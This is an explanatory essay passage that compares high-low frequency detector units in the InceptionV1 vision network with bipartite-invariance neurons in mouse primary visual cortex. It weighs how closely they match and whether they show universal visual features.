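This case falls between a specific prediction and a match found afterwards. Olah and colleagues had named high-low frequency detectors in print two years before the first mouse abstract, so nobody picked them from a long list of network units after seeing the neurons. Entezari and Bair had also used AlexNet to predict that visual cortex would contain neurons that respond to borders between sharp and blurred regions. But neither group specified mouse V1, or what result would count as a failure. If the mouse neurons had been different, probably nobody would have counted it against the network.

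Noticing the resemblance later does have one advantage. Researchers who set out to find high-low frequency detectors might have chosen images or analyses that favoured them. Ding and colleagues didn't specify anything about frequency in their synthesis, so it is harder to dismiss the frequency difference as something they built into the search.

### How closely the units and neurons match

The two descriptions agree that different parts of the receptive field prefer different frequencies, and that this may help to detect boundaries. They differ in several other ways:

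| | InceptionV1 units | Mouse V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fine side | Fine texture in general | A particular texture, in any position |
| Coarse side | Coarse patterns in general | A particular pattern, in a fixed position |
| Images used | Colour photographs and synthetic patterns | Greyscale photographs and images synthesized from the fitted models |
| Place in the system | About a third of the way through | First cortical stage |
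| Evidence about boundaries | Weights to boundary units | Tests in fitted models |

The most important difference is in tolerance. In bipartite invariance, one part of the receptive field tolerates shifts and the other doesn't. Schubert and colleagues describe no such asymmetry, and the inputs to the two sides of their units are close to mirror images. When Ding and colleagues replaced the texture in the shiftable part with one that suited another neuron, the response fell to 74%, so these neurons also respond differently to different fine textures.

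"High frequency" also means a coarser pattern for a mouse than for a person. In the striped images, high-frequency patterns had one light-dark cycle every 6 to 16 degrees of view. Even the finest cycle was about as wide as three thumbs held at arm's length. The fitted models received images of only 64 by 36 pixels, so they couldn't have represented detail as fine as the barbs of a feather.

Researchers could check the match directly by synthesizing 20 varied images for each of the 15 units, as Ding and colleagues did for neurons. If one side of the images stayed fixed while the other shifted, the resemblance would be much closer than anyone has shown.

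### Are these features universal?

The strongest support for universality here is the difference between the two systems. InceptionV1, unlike the mice, learned to label photographs, and no image-trained network was used to fit the models of the mice's neurons. Yet both systems combine high frequencies on one side of a receptive field with low frequencies on the other. A plausible common cause is that objects often differ from their backgrounds in how much fine detail they have. Ding and colleagues note that people also use this cue, and often see the region with finer detail as the object.

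The main reason for doubt is that the shared feature is so general. Many V1 neurons and early units are tuned to frequency, so a later neuron or unit that combined several of them at random might well prefer finer detail on one side. Random weights can produce tuning that looks learned, as they do with number units. Nobody has reported how often this preference appears in an untrained network, so we can't say how surprising the match is.

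The claim also covers brains in general, while the recordings come from one area in one species. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that mice, unlike primates, could not pick out objects independently of their texture. The researchers also found no texture-independent signal for objects in V1 or two other visual areas of the mouse. This doesn't contradict Ding and colleagues, whose neurons depend on particular textures, but it is a reason not to assume that monkeys have the same neurons or use them for the same purpose. Ding and colleagues leave the comparison between species to future work, whereas Karantzas and colleagues made one for dual-feature selectivity and found it in both macaques and mice.

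They have also become more cautious about universality. In the abstract of a 2025 revision of their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, they wrote that the similarity suggested "universal visual representations" governing both biological and artificial systems. They left this out of the abstract of the 2026 paper, and in the discussion they say only that bipartite invariance with a frequency bias may be common to both. This still goes slightly beyond the evidence, because only the frequency bias has been found in both.
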